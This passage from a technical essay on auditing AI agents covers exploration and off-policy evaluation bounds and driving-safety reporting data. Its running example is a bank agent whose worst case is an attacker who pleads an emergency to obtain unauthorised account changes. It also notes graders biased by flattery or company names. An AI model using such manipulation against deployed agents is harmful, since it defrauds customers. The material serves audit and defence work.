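The crossover lies there because a list of that length can include all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of harmful states. Chen and Zhang's lower bound has the same form. For long lists, any algorithm needs a factor of at least the order of log M or S, whichever is smaller, even if it knows the whole list in advance. In the 1,000-state example, their proof requires a list of more than a trillion rewards, so it doesn't show that the factor of 7 for 1,000 rewards is unavoidable. This limitation doesn't affect the correction to Steier's estimate, which needs only the algorithm's upper bound.

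For the agent with four states, the crossover would be at about e⁴, or 55 rewards, instead of 4. The constants that the formulas leave out could easily move the crossover when the numbers are this small.

Saving data is therefore almost never a good reason to explore for every reward. Doing so makes sense when the auditor can't list the candidate harms in advance, or wants to read the results before deciding what counts as harm. Even then, a long list written in advance may be a reasonable substitute, since a million candidate harms would require only about 14 times as much data as one. Computation would increase more, because Chen and Zhang's algorithm works out a new policy for every reward on the list before each learning run.

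### Catastrophes below the threshold

The significance threshold is a serious limitation for safety work. In the 1,000-state example, it is 0.5/(2 × 1,000 × 10²), or 2.5 in a million. If no caller can reach a state with probability above one in a million, the algorithm may never visit that state, and the guarantee still holds.

This is because ignoring such states has little effect on the average score. There are at most SH combinations of state and step to ignore, a caller reaches each with a probability below the threshold of ε/(2SH²), and each can affect the score by at most H points, so the total effect is at most SH × H × ε/(2SH²) = ε/2. This is fine for someone who wants a high average score, but an auditor may care about a single catastrophe.

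Lowering the threshold alone wouldn't help, since an estimate of zero for a harm this rare is also well within ε. The auditor could score the catastrophe as a million points instead of one, but the formulas assume at most one point per step. Dividing every score by a million to meet that assumption also divides ε by a million, which increases the leading term by a factor of 10¹².

Ridel and Cohen's algorithm has a similar blind spot. They define significance by how often their exploration policy takes an action in a state, and prove that no policy spends more than a small share of its time, on the order of ε/H, in the places their learner covers poorly.

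"Rare" here means rare under the best possible attack. If customers trigger a failure by accident once in a million conversations, but a fraudster can trigger it half the time, the state is significant and the algorithm will cover it. The algorithm can miss failures that depend on luck outside the caller's control, such as a database fault at the wrong moment. A low chance of failure per call gives a bank only limited protection, because attackers can automate their calls. A fraudster who makes a million attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

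An auditor who suspects that a particular kind of bad luck matters can let the learner trigger it. In a simulated bank, for example, the auditor can add "cause a database fault now" to the learner's actions. The learner can then easily reach the states that follow a fault, and will explore them like any others. Afterwards, the auditor can combine the findings with the real frequency of faults. This method works only for kinds of bad luck that someone has thought of.

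### Agents with too many states to list

All of these bounds assume few enough states that the learner can visit each significant one many times. An account agent whose state includes the whole conversation has too many possible states for that.

One response is to describe each state and action with d numbers, called features, such as the number of failed checks so far. In a *linear* model, these features are known in advance, and the average of any later quantity is a weighted sum of them. Steier reports that the amount of data needed to explore for every reward then depends on d and H but not on the number of states.

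*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* cites a bound of order d³H⁴/ε² for such models, when the total score of a run is at most 1. The corresponding bound for a table of states is HS²A/ε². The linear bound does not depend on the number of states. With 50 features, 10 steps and 10 actions, it is lower than the bound for a table when there are more than about 3,500 states.

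The features have to be right, however. Suppose they record whether a caller failed a check but not whether the caller pleaded an emergency. If half the failed checks in the data came with a plea, the model will estimate a 25 per cent chance of an unauthorised change for all of them, the average of 10 and 40. It will then estimate the worst case at 57.8 per cent of conversations instead of 78.4. More data from the same mixture of callers would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong figure.

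Steier warns against applying linear guarantees to arbitrary neural network features and suggests a test. The auditor fits the linear model to runs in which the learner acted at random, then checks its predictions on other runs. If the errors grow with the length of the run, the features are inadequate. Passing the test is weaker evidence in a search for worst cases, because random runs may not contain the behaviour that makes the features fail.

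Another family of methods, for *low-rank* models, learns the features from data. Without a safety constraint, the best bound in *Safe Exploration* for these models is of order H³d⁴A²/ε². It doesn't depend on the number of states either, but it grows with the square of the number of actions, which has no practical limit when a caller can type anything.

An auditor can shorten the list by sorting messages into kinds, such as the ten in the example. The guarantee then covers only attacks made up of those kinds, in the wordings that the test used. If the agent is vulnerable to a phrase that no test message contains, the true worst case may be far above the figure that the auditor reports.

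### When exploration does damage

The learner in Jin and colleagues' algorithm tries to reach every state, including those a safety team would most like to avoid. This is harmless in a simulated bank, but on a live system, a learner that tries to reach the state "unauthorised change" will cause unauthorised changes. *Safe Exploration* gives the examples of a self-driving car, which can't try every manoeuvre in traffic, and a mobile phone network, which has to keep its power consumption within limits while its operators experiment.

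The paper's framework, SWEET, keeps the average cost of exploration below a limit. It needs three things in advance: the cost function, the limit, and a baseline policy whose average cost is below the limit by a known margin. It then works as follows:

1. The learner follows the baseline policy and uses the runs to estimate how the environment behaves. It also computes how wrong its predictions could be for any given policy.
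2. When its predictions for the baseline policy are accurate enough, it considers every policy whose predicted cost, plus the possible error, is within the limit.
3. Among these, it runs the policy about which it is most uncertain, updates its estimates and repeats the step.
4. It stops when its predictions are accurate even for the most uncertain policy that it may run.

The planner can then handle any reward function with a new cost and limit, provided that some policy keeps the cost below the new limit by a margin.

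The new limit may allow policies that the old one ruled out, so the learner's predictions must be accurate for those policies too. SWEET achieves this by mixing policies. A policy that would exceed the old limit if used in every run may stay within it if used in a small share of runs, with the baseline policy in the rest. Predictions that are very accurate for the mixture must also be fairly accurate for the policy that exceeds the limit on its own.

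In the bank example, let the cost be the probability of an unauthorised change and the limit 15 per cent. Honest callers are the baseline, with a cost of 13.9 per cent. The pleading attack succeeds 78.4 per cent of the time, so a mixture of the two can include the attack in about 1.7 per cent of conversations before reaching the limit. In 1,000 conversations, that would be 17 attacks, about 13 of them successful. SWEET's guarantee would still hold, because it limits the expected cost of each run, but any particular run could cause harm. The guarantee is therefore not enough for harms that must not happen even once.

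The title's claim that safety adds almost nothing to the data requirement also depends on a large safety margin. This margin is the gap between the limit and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve, and the paper's bound grows with its inverse square. In the example the margin is 0.011, which multiplies the leading term by about 8,000. If the later limit is equally tight, the term is multiplied by about 8,000 again. A tight limit allows only a small share of the risky policy in each mixture, so the predictions for the mixture have to be far more accurate.

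SWEET can limit a harm only if someone has defined it before exploration starts. Suppose the bank's auditor explores a live agent under a limit on unauthorised changes, and a committee later decides that leaking recovery codes is also a harm. The learner may already have caused any number of leaks. An auditor who doesn't yet know what will count as harm therefore has good reason to explore a copy of the agent, connected to a test database, rather than the live agent.

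## When data gathered for one purpose cannot answer another question

An auditor can gather new data by exploring a copy of the agent, but may have only old records. This often happens when an operator updates a system and the auditor has to judge the new version from the old version's logs. Some questions about the new version can't be answered from those logs, no matter how many logs the auditor has.

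### Two worlds with identical logs

Suppose the bank updates the three-state agent to stop its unauthorised changes. The new version refers an unverified caller to a human employee whenever the old version would have changed the caller's account, and otherwise behaves like the old version. The old version referred only verified callers, so its logs don't show how employees treat unverified ones.

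In world A, employees check the caller's identity themselves. In world B, they assume the agent has already done so, as it had before every earlier referral, and make the change.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Employee receives a verified caller | Serves the caller | Serves the caller |
| Employee receives an unverified caller | Checks identity first | Makes the change unchecked |
| Conversations with an unauthorised change, old version | 13.9% | 13.9% |
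| Conversations with an unauthorised change, new version | 0% | 13.9% |

The probability of a logged conversation is the probability of its opening state, multiplied at each step by the probability that the old version takes the logged action and the probability that the environment responds as logged. The worlds differ only in the response to an action that the old version never takes, so all these factors are the same in both. Any given archive is therefore as likely in one world as in the other, and any analysis of it gives the same results with the same probabilities. However many conversations the archive contains, a single estimate of the new version's harm must be wrong by at least 6.95 percentage points in one of the worlds.

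*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about operational logs. If the old policy never produces some combination of state and action, collecting more of its trajectories doesn't guarantee that an estimate of the new policy's value will converge to the true value.

The logs still limit what the rate of unauthorised changes could be. In 86.1 per cent of the new version's conversations, no unverified caller reaches an employee, so the rate must lie between 0 and 13.9 per cent, apart from sampling error. That is enough to show compliance if the regulator's limit is 15 per cent. To narrow the range, the auditor could assume that employees treat all referred callers alike. The auditor can't test this assumption with the logs, but could test it by making a few calls to employees.

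An auditor can still use the old version's logs to score that version under a new criterion. The old version's rate is 13.9 per cent in both worlds, because actions it never takes do not affect its score.

The problem can also arise when the agent stays the same and the callers change. If no honest customer ever pleads an emergency, the agent that gives in to such pleas four times in ten produces the same archive as one that ignores them.

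### Reweighting the old version's conversations

If the old version sometimes made the choices that the new one makes, its logs do contain evidence about the new version. Estimating one policy's value from another policy's data is called off-policy evaluation. The simplest method is *importance weighting*, which gives each logged conversation the weight

w = the product, over all steps, of π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s),

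where π(a | s) is the probability that a version takes action a in state s. The auditor multiplies each conversation's score by its weight and takes the average. The probabilities of the customers' replies don't appear because they are the same for both versions and cancel.

The average is correct in expectation if the old version had some chance of doing everything the new one might do, the auditor knows both versions' probabilities, and customers respond to a given message as they did before.

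Even when all three hold, the method can fail in practice. Suppose the new version makes 20 deterministic choices in a conversation, and the old version would have made each with probability one half. The chance that an old conversation matches the new version throughout is (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. A matching conversation gets a weight of 1,048,576 and all others get zero.

With a million logs, there is a 39 per cent chance that none match, in which case the estimated rate of harm is zero whatever the true rate. If exactly one matches and it contains the harm, the estimate is 105 per cent. The auditor would need about 19 billion logs to obtain 18,445 matching conversations, enough for a margin of error of one percentage point.

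Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of logs keeps the estimate from exceeding 100 per cent, but the estimate may still depend on a single conversation. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a paper on evaluating language model systems, uses this correction where it helps. It also notes that the variance of importance-weighted estimates grows with the average squared weight.

The average squared weight can become very large for a language model, which makes a choice at every token. If the average is only 1.05 per token and the tokens are independent, it reaches about 17,000 for a 200-token reply. Roughly 17,000 logged replies would then provide as much information as one reply from the new version.

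### Weighting visits instead of conversations

In the 20-choice example, the old version makes the right choice half the time at every step. The difficulty comes from requiring all 20 to match at once. *Marginal importance sampling*, the method used in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, avoids this by giving each visit to a state and action its own weight:

w(s, a) = d_new(s, a) / d_old(s, a),

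where d is the occupancy measure. If the agent's earlier choices don't affect the later states, this weight is 2 for a matching choice and 0 for any other. Half of the million logs then provide evidence about each step.

The method requires an additive criterion and a state that records everything relevant to what happens next. If the effects depend on the last three choices, the weight rises to 8. If the state must include the whole conversation, the weight at the last step is again more than a million, and the method offers no improvement. The auditor must also estimate the occupancies, which adds another source of error.

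### Combining weights with a model

A *doubly robust* estimate starts with a model's prediction for the new version and uses weighted logs to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over the logs of

prediction for the new choice + w × (actual score − prediction for the logged choice).

Suppose the old version asked a random half of its customers a second security question, and the new version asks everyone. The criterion is whether the customer gives up. Of the customers who are asked, 20 per cent give up, but a model predicts 15 per cent. The customers who were asked have a weight of 2 and the rest have a weight of 0, so the average correction is ½ × 2 × 5 = 5 percentage points, which brings the estimate to the correct 20 per cent.

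If the model is right but the weights are wrong, the correction averages zero and the estimate is still 20 per cent. The method therefore works if either the model or the weights are right. If the model is wrong and the auditor uses a wrong weight of 2.5, the estimate is 21.25 per cent, compared with 25 per cent from using that weight without a model.

For longer conversations, the auditor makes such a correction at every step. Steier reports that, under standard conditions, the best of these estimators have the lowest possible variance in large samples. But if the old version never asked the second question, every logged conversation has a weight of zero and the estimate is just the model's prediction of 15 per cent.

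A hidden influence on the old version's choices can also bias the result. Suppose the old version asked the second question only when an unrecorded fraud score was high. The customers it asked would then differ from the rest, and the auditor could mistake that difference for an effect of the question. Steier describes a remedy in which the analyst assumes a limit on how strong such influences could be and reports the range of values consistent with it.

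### When the old version is unknown or the new one can run

An archive may contain conversations from several versions of an agent, and the auditor may not know the probabilities with which any version chose its actions. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this by training a model on the logged trajectories and steering the trajectories it generates towards the new agent's behaviour. If the model has learned the distribution of the logs exactly and the steering strength is right, the generated trajectories have the correct distribution. The method can't distinguish worlds A and B, though, because the model would be trained on the same archive in both.

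The auditor can often avoid reweighting by running the new version. *Causal Judge Evaluation* points out that generating text costs much less than having people grade it. An auditor can send last year's opening requests to this year's agent and score the replies. For longer conversations, the auditor also needs new or simulated customers, because the recorded customers were responding to the old version.

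Old grades can lead to wrong audit results even when the replies are new. An auditor might calibrate an automated grader using human ratings of the old version's replies. If the grader overrates flattering replies and the new version flatters more, the grader may rank the two versions in the wrong order. The paper includes a test for this kind of shift.

### How far the old data reach

The *concentrability coefficient* measures how poorly a dataset covers the behaviour of interest. It is the largest value, over all steps, states and actions, of

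dₕ(s, a) / μₕ(s, a),

where d is the occupancy of the policy in question and μ that of the policy that produced the data. Steier defines it for the optimal policy, but an auditor can calculate the same ratio for any version or any kind of caller.

| Policy in question | Source of the data | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| A version that refers verified callers three times in four | The old version, which refers them one time in four | 3 |
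| A caller who pleads an emergency at every chance | Honest callers, who plead one time in 1,000 | about 4,000 |
| A version that refers unverified callers | The old version, which never does | infinite |

The second figure comes from the third step, where the attacker is still unverified and pleading in 36 per cent of conversations, while ordinary callers are in that state in only 0.009 per cent.

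Steier suggests treating an estimated coefficient below 30 as reasonable coverage for improving a policy from old data, being cautious between 30 and 100, and not attempting an improvement above 100. These rules of thumb do not depend on the size of the archive. A million ordinary conversations would contain about 1,000 emergency pleas at the first step and 90 at the third, enough to reveal the weakness despite a coefficient of 4,000. In 1,000 conversations, the auditor would expect only one plea at the first step.

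Another common check is the *effective sample size*, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Steier's default requirements include an effective sample size of at least 200 and a 99th percentile of the weights of at most 30.

The new version in worlds A and B would easily meet both. Of 10,000 old conversations, the roughly 8,610 without an unauthorised change get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0, so the effective sample size is about 8,610 and no weight exceeds 1. The weighted estimate of the new version's harm is zero, although the true figure could be 13.9 per cent.

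The average weight should be close to 1, but here it is 0.861. The missing 0.139 is the share of the new version's conversations that the old one could never have produced. Steier also recommends plotting where each policy goes, which would show the same gap.

An operator can prevent some gaps by adding a little randomness before an update. If the old version had referred one in 100 unverified callers, the coefficient for the new version would be about 10, and 10,000 conversations would include about 140 such referrals. This makes sense only for actions that are safe to try on real customers.

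After an update, it helps to aim new tests at areas the existing data covers poorly. In Steier's illustration, a policy that moves at random on a 10-by-10 grid produces 5,000 runs, but their effective sample size for a trained policy is only 74. Adding 200 runs in the poorly covered areas raises it to 312.

### One archive for many criteria

The search for a worst case can also use existing logs. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much data this search needs when there are many reward functions. Their method uses the logs to estimate where each action leads, then computes the best policy for each reward. The rewards must be known formulas, and the environment must follow the same rules at every step.

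K rewards require on the order of H² log K / (d_m ε²) trajectories, where H is the number of steps and d_m is the share of steps spent on the rarest state-action pair in the data. For every possible reward, log K becomes S, the number of states, which is the same pattern as in exploration.

An auditor with an archive can't improve d_m, the share of logged steps taken up by the rarest combination of state and action. At best, the logs are spread evenly over all S × A combinations, which gives d_m = 1/(SA). With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is one step in 10,000. If the rarest combination instead takes up one step in a million, the auditor needs 100 times as much data.

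Yin and Wang assume that the logging policy reaches every state that any policy could reach. The example of worlds A and B shows that the logging policy must also try every action that could matter in those states. An archive of honest customers who never plead an emergency doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to attacks that rely on such pleas.

The log K formula also holds only when the error ε is small. With 1,000 states and 10 steps, ε must be below about 0.01 points out of a possible 10. For larger errors, another term in the bound determines how much data is needed.

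Yin and Wang prove that, for methods that estimate where actions lead, using one archive to score every version an operator could build requires the extra factor of S, even with a single criterion. If a version can choose between a harmful and a harmless action in each state, allowing every possible version is like allowing every possible set of harmful states. Finding the best policy avoids this factor because the estimates need to be accurate only for policies close to the best.

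### Does it matter why the data were collected?

Experiments with simulated robots suggest that the purpose of data collection can matter a great deal. These experiments test whether a learner can acquire new behaviour from old data, not whether anyone can accurately score an existing system. They are therefore only indirectly relevant to auditing, mainly to the search for worst cases, where the auditor also needs to find new behaviour.

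*Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, ExORL, which has three stages. First, an exploring agent collected data without a reward, usually for a million steps. The researchers then labelled the data with the reward for a particular task. Finally, a learning algorithm trained a policy on the labelled data without further exploration. The researchers compared nine ways of collecting data, including random movement, and five learning algorithms.

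The best-known comparison used two datasets collected with a two-legged body called Walker. One agent explored without a reward, and the other learned to make Walker stand. The researchers used each dataset to train policies for standing, walking, running and flipping. On average, the policies trained on reward-free data scored 106 per cent higher. This figure is for one body, one exploration method and one learning algorithm, and three of the four tasks were new to the agent that had learned to stand.

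Results were weaker on other tasks. Running policies fell well short of the best possible performance for both Walker and Cheetah, another simulated body. With Jaco, a robot arm, random movement produced better data than any of the exploration methods, which often moved the arm out of its workspace. Varied data may therefore not cover the cases that matter to an auditor.

Yarats and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of data while keeping the total amount fixed. On new tasks, a mixture with 25 per cent reward-free data did almost as well as reward-free data alone. This somewhat supports adding a modest number of exploratory conversations to targeted tests.

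Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2022) ran a similar study at about the same time. In *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, they report that data collected for a task were best for that task but could be worse than reward-free data for even a slightly different one. Random movement did nearly as well on average as curiosity-driven exploration. On Walker's walking task, the best reward-free dataset led to a score of 456, compared with 980 for data collected by an agent learning to walk. Yarats and colleagues nearly solved that task with reward-free data, so the exploration method and learning algorithm may matter as much as the absence of a reward.

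Researchers can relabel old data only if they can calculate the new criterion from the records. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that when labels are missing, a learner can often do well by assigning zero reward to every unlabelled step. An auditor can't similarly treat unreviewed conversations as harmless. If reviewers find 30 harms in a random 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, the estimated rate is 3 per cent, but counting the other 9,000 as harmless would reduce it to 0.3 per cent.

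### Learning before the reward is known

More recent methods do most of the learning before they receive a reward. In *zero-shot* reinforcement learning, a system learns from reward-free data and must then produce a policy for a new reward without further training. Many of these systems use *forward-backward* representations, which summarise the states that each policy in a large family tends to visit.

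ExORL's data are still commonly used to test methods. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) uses them to prepare for 16 later tasks. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares six methods on them, with uneven results. Walker's best average score was 918 for walking but 376 for running. On one of Jaco's reaching tasks, the methods' average scores ranged from 2 to 68. On another, several methods' scores varied between training runs by almost as much as their average.

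Poor coverage is one reason for such failures. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that forward-backward methods can overestimate values, and tests more conservative versions. In a worst-case audit, an overestimate could lead the auditor to report an attack that doesn't work, while a conservative method could miss a working one. The auditor should therefore try any suspected attack on the agent itself.

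Most zero-shot methods handle only additive rewards. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) extends zero-shot learning to any differentiable function of the occupancy measure. This could help with non-additive criteria such as the share of account changes that were unauthorised.

Compressing the data also limits which questions it can answer later. Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SUAF*, study a learner that can keep only k features of how actions affect later events. They prove which k features minimise both the average error over random rewards and the error for the worst reward. These errors can differ greatly. Suppose the environment has 1,000 combinations of state and action, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the learner discards a single feature of strength 0.1. For rewards of overall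 size 1, the typical error is about 0.03, but the worst is 0.9. A regulator's criterion could be close to that worst case, so an archive should keep full transcripts as well as any compressed version.

In *From Reward-Free Pretraining to Pareto Fronts* (2026), Azmani, Nowé and Rădulescu test whether one reward-free system can serve several objectives chosen later. Their method searches for the ten best trade-offs in Deep Sea Treasure, a small game in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time taken to reach it. It found all ten in a representative run on each of three versions of the game. When the researchers repeated the search with five random seeds, without retraining the system, it found 94 to 100 per cent of them on average, but on the hardest version only two of the five searches found all ten.

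In a second game, the researchers changed which two of six objectives counted. The system recovered every best trade-off for two pairs of objectives and eight of ten for a third. They acknowledge that the method depends on broad coverage and that both games are small. The method also tries out candidate policies in the game after the objectives are known, so an auditor with only an archive couldn't use it in this form.

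A rough idea of the later objectives can make exploration more useful. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* combines reward-free learning with exploration guided by the objectives and possible preferences among them. Its method outperformed earlier multi-objective methods and used data more efficiently. An auditor with a provisional list of harms could likewise direct some exploratory tests towards those harms and keep the other tests open-ended.

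## What the records leave out: driving reports and AI agent transcripts

An auditor can reuse old data only if the records contain the facts that the new criterion needs. Millions of records from the right system may still lack them because the log's designer left out a field, defined the event differently, or counted failures without counting the occasions when a failure could have happened. More records of the same kind reduce random error but don't fill these gaps.

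Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that people often read monitoring data as if it had been designed for comparing systems. Their example is automated driving, where American regulators publish reports that companies must file. The paper contains no new measurements, but the regulators' own descriptions of their data support its argument.

### Takeovers of test cars

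In 2014, California began requiring companies that tested self-driving cars on its public roads to report their "disengagements" every year. These were occasions when the technology failed or a test driver had to take over for safety. The reports also gave each company's test mileage, so readers could rank the companies by miles per disengagement. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warned against this, describing the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies" in its press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026).

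Suppose one company tests in a busy city centre and tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts, while another tests on quiet suburban roads and tells its drivers to wait. The first reports 50 takeovers in 100,000 miles and the second reports 5. Nobody can tell from these figures whose cars are safer. If both companies drove ten times as far and reported 500 and 50, the takeover rates would be more precise but no more useful for comparing safety.

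The reports also left out tests on private roads, in other states and in simulation, as well as all driving under the permits for commercial service.

California stopped requiring disengagement reports in April 2026. The DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies must now report mileage, system failures, hard braking and "immobilisations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away.

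Nobody had logged immobilisations, for example, so rereading the old disengagement reports wouldn't produce a count of them. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that the DMV had learned of them only from social media and news reports. In 2023, San Francisco's transport authority thought that the stops the public reported were probably a fraction of the total, because most reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice.

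The new braking reports will create a similar problem for later criteria. A company must report whenever a test car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A researcher who later wants to count gentler braking, or braking on slower streets, won't find those events in these reports. The researcher could count both from the cars' continuous speed records if the companies keep them.

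### Crash reports without mileage

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the reports help the agency find safety defects. One crash can be enough to reveal a defect. The California State Assembly paper describes a 2021 crash of a Pony.ai test car that led investigators to find a software fault and resulted in a recall.

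Crash reports aren't enough to compare companies, because NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. A company with more crashes may simply have more cars on the road.

Even the number of reported crashes depends partly on what a company can detect. Driverless fleets usually have good sensors and send data back quickly, but the maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may not hear of a crash unless the owner reports it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* says that Ford learned of one fatal crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of another from federal investigators after a month. A manufacturer with better monitoring could therefore look more dangerous in NHTSA's count.

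The definition of a reportable crash has changed too. In June 2025, NHTSA added a minimum level of property damage for reporting minor crashes involving automated driving systems. If reported crashes fell after that date, the cause could be safer cars or the exclusion of crashes below the new minimum.

Companies also influence what outsiders can read. They can ask NHTSA to withhold three things an auditor would often need: the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. In 2023 California revoked the permit of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after claims that it had paused a crash video before the part where its car dragged a pedestrian.

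### What mileage adds

Lin and colleagues contrast these counts with a 2024 study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which covers 7.14 million miles that Waymo robotaxis drove without a human driver. Because they knew the mileage, the researchers could calculate crash rates. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), the rate was 80 per cent lower than human benchmarks for crashes with a reported injury and 55 per cent lower for police-reported crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash.

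By June 2026, Waymo's own total had reached 271.3 million miles. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. The human figure includes an adjustment for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without it, the human figure would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74 per cent.

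These comparisons cover a few cities and exclude freeways. More miles on the same streets wouldn't make the conditions more representative, so even ten times as many would reveal little about icy mountain roads.

Access also conflicts with independence, as Lin and colleagues point out. Waymo has the best data on its cars and a strong interest in the result. It publishes the identifiers of the crash reports it uses, so outsiders can check its crash counts, but they must rely on the company for the mileage.

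### A new definition for old crashes

Driverless car companies report minor bumps that most people would never report to the police. To make the comparison with human drivers fairer, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) applied a new criterion to old federal reports, which was whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. All three researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation.

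They started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded 239 that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes or occurred while a person was driving, and two more with inadequate descriptions. They then read the remaining 736 and judged that 159, or 22 per cent, met or might meet the criterion. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each judgment, and all three discussed the cases where no two agreed.

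Driverless Waymo cars had driven about 50 million miles and were involved in 64 of the 159 crashes. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent below the human rate of 4.06.

This result depends heavily on the definition of a crash. Jang sets no minimum severity and counts 455 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in nearly the same period. Dividing by 50 million miles gives 9.1 per million, more than twice the human rate of police-reported crashes. The same fleet can look twice as dangerous as human drivers or a third as dangerous, depending on whether the analyst excludes minor crashes.

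Deciding which crashes to remove takes judgment, but modest mistakes wouldn't reverse the conclusion. To match the human rate, 203 Waymo crashes would have to meet the criterion, more than three times as many as the researchers found. The evidence about deaths is much weaker. The study found no fatal crashes, but at the human rate about one would be expected in 50 million miles, and there would be a one-in-three chance of seeing none. In this case, more driving would strengthen the evidence.

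The choice of comparison area can also affect the result. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a 35 per cent reduction for San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of crash. IIHS also compared Waymo with drivers across a wider region that includes Oakland, while Waymo adjusted its benchmark to the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

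### Questions that old reports can answer

Some new questions can be answered without the missing data. Jang asks whether driverless cars have a different mix of crash types from human drivers. The answer depends on each type's share of all crashes, which is the same whether it is calculated from crash counts or from crashes per mile. The study can therefore include companies that don't publish their mileage.

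Two differences held up under every definition of severity that Jang tried. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers' crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. However, a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean a lower rate. A fleet with half the human share of single-vehicle crashes but three times as many crashes per mile overall would have 1.5 times the human rate of single-vehicle crashes.

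An existing field can also provide information that its designers didn't plan to collect. The federal form has no field for whether a driverless car was empty, but the field for whether all passengers wore seat belts includes an option for no passengers. Jang used this to show that 52 per cent of driverless cars in crashes were empty. Since an empty car has nobody in it to injure, excluding empty cars reduced the gap between driverless and human drivers in the share of crashes that caused injuries by about 42 per cent.

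Other fields are misleading because companies fill them in differently. When a car is driverless, Waymo lists the driver as "none" and Cruise lists a remote operator. An analyst who selects "none" for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

Counting every tow as a sign of a serious crash exaggerates the severity of driverless crashes, because a company may tow a lightly damaged car that can't resume driving itself. By that definition, reversing crashes made up a share of serious crashes more than ten times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no driverless reversing crashes remained in the comparison.

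### When a language model reads the reports

Teoh and colleagues call their method of reading every report "unsustainable" as fleets grow. Jang instead used a language model to classify the written accounts, then checked its answers against fields the model hadn't seen in the same reports.

The model was right about 98 per cent of the time on injury severity and 95 per cent on whether an airbag had deployed, but only 74 per cent on the type of crash.

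Overall accuracy can also hide failures on rare cases. In a check on which vehicle had hit the other, the reports' other fields showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes. The model identified only seven of them. The 26 made up about 11 per cent of the crashes in the check, so a model that always answered "struck" would have been right about 89 per cent of the time. Jang attributes the misses to the companies' wording, which influenced the model even though it was instructed to consider only how the vehicles had touched.

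Some errors came from missing information. Of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the model classified 20 as not worth reporting to the police, because their accounts didn't mention the airbag. A better reader would have had the same problem with those accounts.

Jang also edited 50 accounts to see whether the model followed its rules for judging what people would report to the police. Adding a relevant fact, such as an injury, raised the rating in at least 94 per cent of cases. Edits that should have made no difference changed the rating in about 18 per cent, and changing only the company's name did so in 14 per cent. An auditor comparing companies should therefore hide their names from the model.

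### How grading errors affect an audit

Suppose a harm occurs in 1 per cent of the account agent's conversations, and an automated grader catches 90 per cent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. The grader flags 2.88 per cent of all conversations, nearly three times the true rate of harm, however large the archive is.

If the auditor knows both error rates, they can correct the result:

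true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of harms caught − false-alarm rate).

The corrected harm rate here is (2.88 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 1 per cent. In practice, the auditor has to estimate the error rates by reading conversations. If they estimate the false-alarm rate from 1,000 harmless conversations, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points. This makes the corrected rate uncertain by about one point, which is as large as the harm rate itself.

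Reading 1,000 randomly chosen *flagged* conversations would be more useful. About 31 per cent would contain the harm, so the auditor could estimate that the grader had found harm in 0.90 per cent of all conversations, plus or minus 0.08 percentage points. To estimate how many harms the grader missed, the auditor would still have to read some unflagged conversations or insert known cases into the archive.

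### Searching Anthropic's test transcripts

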